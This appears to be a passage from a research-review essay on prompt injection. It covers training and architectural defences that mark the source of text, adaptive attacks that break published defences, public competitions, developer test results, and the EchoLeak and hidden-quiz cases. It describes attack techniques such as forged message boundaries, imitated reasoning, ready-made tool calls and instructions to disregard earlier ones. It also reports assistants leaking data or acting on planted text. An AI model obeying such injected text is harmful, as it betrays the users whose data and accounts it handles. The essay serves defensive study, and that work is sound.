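Even this model used a shortcut, giving special weight to whatever came at the start of the conversation. If a few general remarks preceded the real task in the system message, it followed that task less reliably and the user's attack more often. In one test, adding the first such remarks cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Remarks placed after the task did much less harm. To check that the task's distance from the start was responsible, and not the content of the remarks, the researchers inserted blank text instead, and separately changed the numbers that encode each token's position. Both changes had a similar effect.

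More examples with varied openings reduced this problem too. Wang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that patching one shortcut after another will be enough, and they propose marking the roles more clearly in the model's input. Their results suggest that a model will learn to use the role tag only when the training data contains no easier clue. The same concern applies to Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues' examples, which rule out the wording as a clue but not the order of the messages.

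### Practice in saying who spoke

Edelman and colleagues tested part of the remedy suggested by the principal explanation, first in a model small enough to examine closely. The model had two layers and read artificial conversations in which users, tools and the assistant each drew on a different mix of words. They trained it in three stages, meant to resemble a real model's history. In the first stage, most text had nothing separating the speakers, and a tenth separated them with ordinary words. In the second, special tokens separated the speakers. In the third, some messages contained words typical of another speaker, and the model had to respond according to the true speaker.

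After the second stage, the network resisted imitation markers but not misplaced content. After the third, the reverse was true, and an attack that used both cues still mostly worked. The network had stopped relying on the words near the end of a message and instead relied on the latest text that resembled the start of one, whether or not the marker was genuine.

The training data could not have corrected this. Edelman and colleagues show how with a simplified network that they built by hand. When it looks for the speaker, the weight it gives to a role word depends partly on the marker before it, through the sum

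*m* = *r* + *ηf*.

Here *r* measures whether a genuine marker comes just before the role word, *f* measures whether an imitation does, and *η* is how far the network trusts imitations. The last two stages of training contained no imitations, so *f* was always zero and every value of *η* gave the same answers and the same score, from trusting imitations completely to ignoring them. The rules "obey any instruction in view" and "obey my user" were similarly difficult to tell apart.

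The researchers then tried the same thing on Qwen3.5-27B, using their "who said what" test. They trained one copy on misplaced content and another on imitation markers, then tested both on examples neither had seen.

| Test | Original | Trained on misplaced content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misplaced content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
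| Markers imitating Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Markers imitating other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy became perfect at handling the kind of deception it was trained on, including new examples. Apart from the 36.2%, neither improved on the other kind. So models can learn attribution quickly, but they may learn a rule about one cue, such as "don't trust style", rather than the rule about where genuine boundaries lie.

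These scores measure the model's answers about who spoke, and Edelman and colleagues didn't report whether the retrained copies also obeyed fewer injections. If a copy learned to attribute misplaced content correctly but still obeyed it, that would seriously weaken the principal explanation for that model. If it stopped obeying without any practice in refusing, that would be among the best evidence for the explanation so far.

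### Whether failed transfer refutes a diagnosis

Role confusion could still be the underlying fault, even though training against it didn't carry over. The principal explanation predicts that a model will resist new disguises once it relies on the genuine boundary, and neither copy of Qwen had to learn to rely on it. The explanation doesn't predict that practice with one cue will teach a model about the other.

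A failure is weak evidence against an explanation if it was likely even with the explanation being right. Suppose that training on a single cue would fail to carry over 90% of the time if the explanation were right and 95% of the time if it were wrong. A failure would then multiply the odds in favour of the explanation by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which barely changes them. Now suppose the training varied style, markers, position and task together, and would fail 30% of the time if the explanation were right and 90% if it were wrong. A failure would then cut the odds to a third of what they were. These percentages are invented, but the narrow experiments so far are much more like the first case.

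Training can also go badly because of details unrelated to any diagnosis of why models obey injections. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same kinds of prompt with answers from different sources. When the model itself had written the answers, 0.5% of attacks succeeded on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results. When GPT-5, a stronger model, had written them, 28.5% succeeded. Someone who had tried only GPT-5's answers might have blamed the idea behind the training.

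Successful transfer should be interpreted with the same caution, because the methods that achieved it combined several remedies. The clearest pattern is that swapping the positions of commands and data helped against attacks absent from training in both experiments that tried it. This supports the separation explanation and the part of the principal explanation that concerns rank, because in both experiments the model could tell commands from data only by their position in the conversation. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model on equal amounts of each recommended kind of data, then test every copy against undisguised strangers, new wordings and new disguises.

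None of these experiments trained a model on a description of good character or on reasons for ranking its principals, both of which Anthropic's constitution tries to provide, but two results bear on how much stated principles might achieve. Wallace and colleagues found that a written hierarchy helped GPT-3.5 little when the model had not been trained to follow it. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini with a safety policy in the system message, and its rate of unsafe behaviour was 6.6% before their training and 0.7% after. The training had used simple conflicts and no such policies, so practice in ranking messages seems to have made the model better at acting on principles it could already read.

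The experiments also didn't reward models for asking when they were unsure. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues do give one example of a model that began to ask without being taught to. A user wanted an analysis of a software project whose README included an instruction to run an installer. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B tried to run it. After training, it summarised the project and asked the user first. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration, but asking first is what OpenAI's rules call for.

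## Experiments in building the source of text into the model

Wang and colleagues suspected that models rely on shortcuts because the usual prompt format marks roles too weakly. A few tokens at the start of a message identify its role, and hundreds of tokens of email may follow. Several groups have therefore changed the model so that every token carries a marker of its source.

These experiments test the separation explanation by trying the remedy that follows from it, which is to mark the source of text more clearly. If an assistant sends the invoices because it can't separate text to act on from text to process, clearer marking should help, even if developers keep rewarding exactly the same answers. Marking should change little if the assistant knows that the supplier wrote the request and obeys anyway. The most informative experiments train one model with the marking and one without it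 on the same data, which contains no attacks.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define a score for this. They treat a model as a function *g*(*s*, *d*) of a task *s* and some data *d*. They then take a short extra instruction *x*, which they call a probe (unrelated to the linear probes that read hidden states), and add it either to the task or to the data. The separation score is

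sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ],

where *D* measures how much the model's answers differ between the two cases and E is the average over many tasks, texts and probes. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would answer identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can list every answer a real model might give, so they also define a version that needs only the model's output. Each probe comes with a witness, a word that should appear in the answer if the model carries out the probe and rarely otherwise. In one case, the task is to judge the mood of a passage about a product launch. A probe in the passage asks for the name for a group of crows, and the witness is "murder". Llama 3 8B judged the mood and also answered the probe, while Gemma 7B only judged the mood.

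Here is an invented example with five cases:

| Case | Witness appears with the probe in the task | Witness appears with the probe in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No |

The model followed the probe in four of the five cases, so its utility score is 4/5, or 80%. In two of those four cases, it ignored the same probe when the probe was in the data, so its separation score is 2/4, or 50%. Case 5 doesn't count towards separation because the model ignored that probe everywhere.

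The two scores need to be read together. Suppose a model follows each probe independently with probability *a*, wherever the probe appears. Its separation score will be about 1 − *a*, so a model that follows a quarter of all probes would score about 75% without distinguishing instructions from data. The separation score also measures behaviour rather than knowledge, so a model that recognised data perfectly but followed the instructions in it anyway would score badly.

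Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested models on 9,160 cases and found that none separated instructions from data well. Careful prompts and further training either did little to improve this or made the models less useful.

### A mark on every token

A language model first uses a lookup table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "forward" gets the same embedding whether the user or the supplier wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) starts its formal analysis from the fact that no fixed feature of these embeddings distinguishes trusted from untrusted text. The network has to learn to infer the source from the role tags, and the two-layer mechanism described by Edelman and colleagues shows that it can.

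Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add the source at this first step. They sort text into four segments (system, user, data and the model's own output) and learn one extra list of numbers for each. The network then receives

**e**<sub>m</sub> = **E**<sub>token</sub>[*x*<sub>m</sub>] + **E**<sub>segment</sub>[*h*<sub>m</sub>],

where *x*<sub>m</sub> is the token at position *m* and *h*<sub>m</sub> is its segment. Every word of the supplier's email would carry the "data" numbers, however long the email was.

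One experiment trained Llama 2 13B with and without the segments on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions. The comparison model had special tokens marking the boundaries between instructions and data. Every test attack contained a request to print a certain word, and the attacks differed in the text leading up to it.

| Form of the injected text | Resisted with boundary tokens | Resisted with segment embeddings |
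|---|---|---|
| A plain command | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| A command to disregard earlier instructions | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| A command after a run of escape characters | 69.2% | 78.9% |
| A command after an imitation of a finished reply | 7.2% | 40.4% |

Average resistance rose by 15.75 points, although neither model had seen an attack in training. When both models were also trained on attacks, they resisted these four attacks almost perfectly. The segments then helped mainly against variants that also put injected text at the start of the data, where resistance was 82.9% with boundary tokens and 90.3% with segments.

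Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark data in a different way. They leave the embeddings of instructions alone and rotate those of data by 90 degrees. In practice, this means taking the numbers in pairs, swapping each pair and changing one sign:

(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub>, …) → (−*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, −*x*<sub>4</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, …).

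An embedding of (3, 1, −2, 5) would become (−1, 3, −5, −2) when the token appears in an email. The rotation is fixed, so the only extra thing the model has to learn is what the rotated form means. The application decides which text to rotate, and nothing a stranger writes can undo the rotation.

They trained six base models on a version of Alpaca without attacks, each in an ordinary form, with segment embeddings and with rotation. Even the ordinary form had boundary tokens and a prompt saying which part was which. These are the separation scores for four of the six:

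| Model | Ordinary | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Mistral 7B, a fifth model, had the largest gain, 44.1 points, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. A model that ignored the source would gain about 20 points from a drop that large, by the 1 − *a* rule. Lower utility can't explain the result for Qwen3 8B, whose utility rose from 58.9% to 66.3%.

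Rotation also made injections less successful. On one benchmark of commands hidden in text, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On the print-a-word attacks, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the drop varied widely between models. Success fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B and only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

On Llama 2 13B and the same four kinds of attack, segment embeddings improved average resistance by only about one point here, compared with 15.75 in Wu and colleagues' own tests. The two teams used different versions of the training data and chose their training settings differently, which may account for the gap. A gain that depends so much on such details is weak support for any diagnosis.

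The best evidence in *ASIDE* is an intervention on 1,000 cases with a probe in the data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues removed the rotation that marks data from the embeddings of the probe's words, as if those words were instructions. The wording and position stayed the same, but the model obeyed nearly twice as often. This is close to the patching experiment that would replace only a model's information about source. It shows that the mark itself affects obedience in these models, which is hard to reconcile with a settled willingness to obey whoever is speaking.

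They also looked at hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, using a direction that responds to instruction-like text. In the ordinary model, this direction was active on 39% of the tokens in probes that served only as data. With rotation, the figure was 15%. The separation explanation predicts this kind of drop in how much of the data registers as instructions.

### Layers, gaps and streams

A mark added at the start may fade as the text passes through the network. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues saw this with segment embeddings, where a linear probe could at first tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly but did no better in later layers than on the ordinary model. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, had proposed a remedy, which is to add the mark again at every layer:

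**x**′<sub>ij</sub> = **x**<sub>ij</sub> + **S**<sub>j</sub>[*k*<sub>i</sub>].

Here **x**<sub>ij</sub> is the hidden state of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, *k*<sub>i</sub> is the token's privilege level, and **S**<sub>j</sub> is a small learned table for that layer. For Llama 3.1 8B with three levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters to a model of eight billion.

They tested it with attacks optimised using the network's internal calculations. The table gives attack success after preference training (DPO) against injections.

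| Model | No training against injections | Boundary tokens | Segment embeddings | Mark at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The last three columns share the same training data and method, so the differences between them come from how each design builds the source of text into the model. But all three designs were also trained to ignore injections, so the experiment can't show what marking the source would do alone. Fixed attacks didn't help compare the designs, because even the models without that training obeyed at most 3.8% of them. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) takes the idea further by using each token's origin to constrain how information flows through the network, and reports that the model also withstands attacks optimised against it.

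Wang and colleagues marked the source of text using the position numbers that every model already assigns to its tokens. A model uses these numbers to determine how far apart two tokens are. They left a gap in the numbering between the system message and the user's message. If the user's first token would have been number 9, a gap of 512 makes it number 521, and the numbering continues normally from there. The order of the words doesn't change, but every system token is now 512 positions further from every user token.

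They trained models with and without the gap on the same harmless examples. With the gap, Llama 3 8B's resistance to attempts to extract the system message rose from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to attempts to force it to grant access rose only from 33% to 37%, and its resistance to one of the other two attacks fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma 2 9B improved from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on forced access. Training the boundary tokens more heavily changed none of Llama's four results by more than three points, which suggests that marking every token has an effect that strengthening the boundary doesn't.

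The same experiments also limit how much a weak mark can explain. Training on swapped messages, with the numbering unchanged, helped Llama more than the gap did on both extraction and forced access. The ordinary role tags were apparently clear enough for the model to do far better once the training data encouraged it to use them.

The most radical design, from *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single sequence with a separate stream for each role. At each step the model reads the next token of every input stream and writes the next token of every output stream. Each stream has its own position count and its own learned embedding. A token can still draw on everything that came earlier in any stream, which the assistant needs in order to summarise an email.

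They trained two base models on Alpaca, once in this form and once with everything in a single stream. Attack success on the print-a-word test fell from 76.0% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% for Qwen3 4B. In a game where attackers try to extract a password, attack success barely changed (from 97.6% to 96.2%, and from 98.8% to 95.7%). Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B in the *ASIDE* tests obeyed only 60.3% of similar attacks. The attacks also arrived in the user's stream, so these results concern only the separation between system and user, and a supplier's email would need its own stream.

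### What a clearer mark can show

Rotation and separate streams made models safer without training them on examples of attacks or changing which answers scored well. This is evidence against values being the full explanation, because a model that already knew whose words it was obeying would not have benefited from a better label of their source.

These tests don't show whether models obey injected instructions because they can't separate commands from data or because they mistake the supplier of a text for their user. In every test, the same mark identifies both which text is data and which text came from the supplier, so it could correct either failure. The designers recommend much the same fix but disagree about what it repairs. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues trace injection to the missing separation between instructions and data, while *Origin Is All You Need* attributes it to the lack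 of a way to distinguish authorised sources from sources without authority.

Wu and colleagues' results weakly support the principal explanation, which predicts two of their findings. The attack that imitates a finished reply, making the next command look like a new request from the user, succeeded against the ordinary model far more often than a plain command did. Segment embeddings also helped most against this attack (33 points, compared with 7 for the plain command). But this attack also left much more room for improvement, and it may have worked by suggesting that the first task was over.

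A better test would use tasks in which the user authorises the model to act on text from outsiders, such as replying to new mail. A model that had learned never to act on marked text would handle such tasks badly, while one that had learned that the mark means an outsider wrote the text could still do what its user had authorised. None of these groups ran that comparison. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues deliberately kept to single exchanges with fixed roles, and treat the contents of emails as data in every case.

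The other gap, which Edelman and colleagues point out, is that nobody had tested role embeddings, position gaps or separate streams on text that imitates the special tokens between messages. A forged boundary in an email would still be marked as part of the email, so a model that relied on the mark would recognize the forgery. But ordinary training gives the model no reason to rely on the mark alone, because in harmless conversations the mark always agrees with the boundaries and the style. *LTBD* (2026), which trains new boundary tokens while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, makes the same point: "structural separation alone does not ensure that an LLM will respect the boundary".

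The nearest result in *ASIDE* supports this. One of its attacks imitates the plain headings that the prompt uses to introduce an instruction and a response. With injected text both before and after the data, Llama 3.1 8B resisted it 15.9% of the time with rotation and 14.9% without. Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with rotation. Both models still mostly obeyed even though every word of the false headings carried the data mark. Qwen3 8B, by contrast, resisted about nine times in ten, so some models learn to use the mark against a disguise.

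These failures show that a model can have an unmistakable mark in its input and not act on it. Training may have left a willingness to obey in place, but a simpler explanation is that the mark and the headings never conflicted in the training examples. Adding examples in which they conflict would test this. If the Llama models then resisted disguises that weren't in their training data, the original fault was a lack of practice in using the source.

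### Limits set outside the model

Other designs leave the model as it is and restrict what untrusted text can cause. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues mention two, CaMeL (by Debenedetti and colleagues) and FIDES (by Costa and colleagues), which control the flow of instructions and data from outside the model. In the invoice case, a system like these might let the assistant send files only to addresses that the user had supplied. The invoices would then not be sent, whether the assistant had mistaken the supplier for its user, taken data for a command or knowingly obeyed a stranger. Because the system would work in all three cases, its success would not be evidence for any of the three explanations, and developers can use it before the question is settled. They can also combine it with a model that marks its sources.

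## Adaptive attacks, developers' test results and cases from use

Many defences against injection score almost perfectly, but often only against a fixed set of known attacks. Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rate on AgentDojo, for example, was measured with attacks older than the defence. An adaptive attack imitates a real attacker, who can study a defence and keep changing the planted text until something works.

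### Defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two mainly address jailbreaks and the other ten address injection. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they expected to work best. In most of these attacks, a program proposed a text and revised it based on the model's response. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

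| Defence | Method | Success of the automatic adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's request | 96% |
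| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, attack success rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. In the adaptive tests, the attacker had plenty of computing power and could keep searching, so the 96% for Meta-SecAlign is best read as the share of test cases in which the search eventually found a text that worked. It doesn't mean that 96 of every 100 emails from an attacker would succeed.

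On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human attack counted as successful if any one participant succeeded, so a typical participant may have succeeded very rarely.

### What the gap does and doesn't show

Training experiments provide good evidence that models learn surface cues about what attacks look like. But the gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks doesn't prove that the defended models had memorised only those cues.

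Suppose a model gives each passage *x* a score *s*(*x*) for how strongly it should act on it, and acts when the score is above a threshold *τ*. The two kinds of test then measure different things:

- a fixed test estimates how often *s*(*x*) > *τ* when *x* comes from a list of old attacks;
- an adaptive test asks whether *s*(*x*) > *τ* for any *x* that the attacker can find.

The first figure can be tiny even for a model that fails the second test almost every time. Learned distinctions are rarely exact, so among billions of possible passages there will usually be some that the model misclassifies. Nasr and colleagues compare their results with image recognition, where small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool a classifier. Those classifiers still label ordinary new photographs correctly, so they have clearly learned more than a list of examples.

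All three explanations therefore predict the gap and differ only in what the score represents. If it measures how much a passage reads like a command, the search will find an unusually command-like passage. If it measures how much a passage seems to come from the user, the search will find one that closely resembles the user's own writing. If the model obeys strangers even when it has identified them as strangers, but has learned to refuse some of their requests, the search will find a form of request it hasn't learned to refuse.

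Knowing how quickly the search succeeded would be more informative. A model that had only memorised old attacks should fail on the first few new wordings, while one with a good but imperfect grasp of sources should take much longer to break. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks, which gives some support to memorisation.

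Against the defences that rely on training, the automatic attacker mostly succeeded by posing as a system message, which fits the explanation that models fail to recognise their principal. But an example that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's, which is closer to giving a false reason than to claiming a false identity. Because a search stops at the first weakness it can exploit, its results show one way to fool a model, not necessarily the main one.

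Researchers could test these explanations by running the same attack search twice, once without restrictions and once requiring every passage to name its outside author openly. If the restricted search did almost as well, disguise would matter little. If it mostly failed, that would considerably strengthen the explanation that models fail to recognize who their principal is.

### A public competition

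*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with human attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario the model was doing an ordinary task for a user, and the attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page. The harmful action was close to the task, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model also hid what it had done from the user.

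Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models obeyed more often than these figures show, because an attack also had to be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment test in about half of those. However, the attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which action they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.

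More capable models were not easier to attack. The correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science exam was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The developer's training seems to matter more than the model's general ability. This counts against a simple version of the values explanation, in which models that follow instructions better obey everyone more. However, the developers with the strongest models may also have done the most safety training.

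The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Attempts that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded most often, but only 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Promises of reward or threats of punishment, which don't require a disguise, succeeded 4.0% of the time. If misidentifying the speaker caused nearly all the failures, we might expect disguises to outperform other strategies by more. However, the average attempt combined about four strategies, and most of the models had written reasoning switched off, which makes the comparison less clear.

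Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. This time, two of the three strategies that carried over best imitated either the markers that separate messages or entire user and assistant messages. This fits better with the explanation that models fail to recognize their principal. The third strategy supplied a ready-made tool call.

The attacks also transferred unevenly between models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that these attacks are just stronger. An attack that beats a robust model will usually beat a less robust one too, whichever explanation of why models obey injected instructions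 is right.

Newer models resist attacks better. In the repeated runs, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of the current Gemini 4 models.

### Developers' own results

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives prompt injection results for three settings. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for the model with written reasoning turned on.

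| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards in coding and computer use are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The zero in the last row prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but that zero is the result for the model with these outside safeguards. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Only the results without safeguards bear on the three explanations.

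The tests also differ in how adaptive they are. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automatic attacker practised on earlier models and then used what it had learned against Opus 5. A model could do well on this test partly because attacks that worked on its predecessors don't work on it.

In an earlier browsing test, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8 comes from a different test, with attacks by professional testers, so it doesn't show that the newer model was more vulnerable.

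A model can resist injected instructions much better in one setting than in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browsing attempts. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, succeeded in 0.93% of browsing attempts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complains that Anthropic reported Mythos 5's weaker resistance to injection quietly, under a reassuring headline.

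Written reasoning had no consistent effect either. It cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. These differences are easier to explain by a skill that the model has learned in some settings and not others than by a settled willingness to obey strangers. Such uneven learning is consistent with both the separation and principal explanations. But the attackers and their goals also differed between settings, so part of the variation may come from the tests.

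OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks sent directly through chat and higher ones against attacks sent through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If models relied mainly on role tags, they should resist attacks through tools more easily, because a tool has no authority of its own. But the chat attacks may have been weaker, which would also explain the difference.

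Anthropic also compared its models with other companies' models on 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. The last column shows what the 15-attempt figure would be if every attempt were independent.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts |
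|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI now have newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so these figures describe mid-2026.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a user less than it seems to if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

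*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, as the last table suggests, and Opus 5's computer-use results show this most clearly. If attempts were independent, a 0.54% success rate would give the attacker a 66% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at a scenario. The attacker should then have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but it succeeded in only one. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in that scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

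When *p* varies between scenarios, putting its average into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose the average is again 1%, but because one scenario in ten has a 10% success rate and the rest can't be broken. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the weak ones and none of the others, so the overall chance of success is about 10%, compared with the 63% the formula gives.

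The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because an adaptive attacker learns from failure. If *p* is the success rate of a first attempt, later attempts may do better. An attacker who will accept any victim also doesn't need to try the same assistant twice. An email that works on 0.2% of assistants should succeed about 20 times on average if sent to 10,000 of them, even if the attempts are not independent.

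VentureBeat reported success rates for repeated injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, taken from Anthropic's system card. On a graphical interface with reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Opus 4.6 was also the model in the public challenge Willison described, where it withstood about 6,000 emails. If those emails were independent attempts of equal quality, the success rate would be below about 0.05% at 95% confidence, hundreds of times lower than 17.8%. The assistant in the challenge worked under written rules against acting on emails and had only one secret to protect. The difference shows that we can learn little about a model from a success rate without considering the setting in which it was measured.

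### EchoLeak

Test results give rates, but individual cases can sometimes show which step went wrong. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files to answer employees' questions. In the demonstration, an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential material into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the material to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

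Several protections outside the model failed. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email, which was written as though it addressed its human recipient. Copilot also placed a stranger's text beside private documents, and the software sent out data without requiring anyone's approval.

It is harder to tell where the model itself went wrong. The employee hadn't mentioned the email to Copilot, so the model did not interpret delegated authority too broadly. A failure at step one, two or four would have produced the same leak, and the public account of the attack covers Copilot's inputs and outputs, not how the model represented the source.

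### A sixth question in a quiz of five

In the next case, the assistants wrote down part of what they had noticed. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, Howard also hid a sixth question that software could extract but a reader couldn't see.

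Neither assistant added a question when given the ordinary version, but both correctly solved the sixth question in the altered version. Claude noted that this question wasn't on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Before solving it, Codex also noted that the question wasn't part of the visible quiz and wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as "document content, not instructions".

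Howard had hidden other requests in the same file, including one for a cryptographic signature and one for the model's identity, and the assistants didn't comply with any of them. Each assistant had only one run per version of the quiz, which is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment shows that an assistant can reject some planted requests and carry out another from the same document.

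Both assistants noticed the sixth question, and neither seems to have thought the user had typed it. If there was a mistake, it came at step three, in deciding whether the hidden question should be answered. The user had asked for answers to the quiz, which gave it some authority over the work. Every visible question was also an instruction in a document, such as to factor or solve something, so a rule that separated commands from data couldn't allow the first five questions and exclude the sixth. The sixth differed from the others in that the user had no way of seeing it.

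The assistants may not have made a mistake. Under OpenAI's rules for uncertain cases, a model should make its best guess and say so prominently, and both assistants disclosed the extra question. The user lost only a few seconds of reading. The assistants knew the question was hidden and answered it anyway, but this supports the values explanation only if they also expected the user to object.

Howard is concerned that a document added to the task. This is harmless in a quiz, but the same behaviour could matter if the document were a list of payments and the hidden line were one more payment.

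### Why harmless requests may fare differently

If an assistant accurately judged the harm a mistake could do, it would treat the quiz question and the hidden payment differently. Answering an unwanted algebra question does almost no harm, so the assistant has little reason to stop and ask. Training also encourages it to answer without asking, because the practice attacks that developers use often try to steal a secret or break a rule, and a harmless extra question doesn't resemble those attacks.

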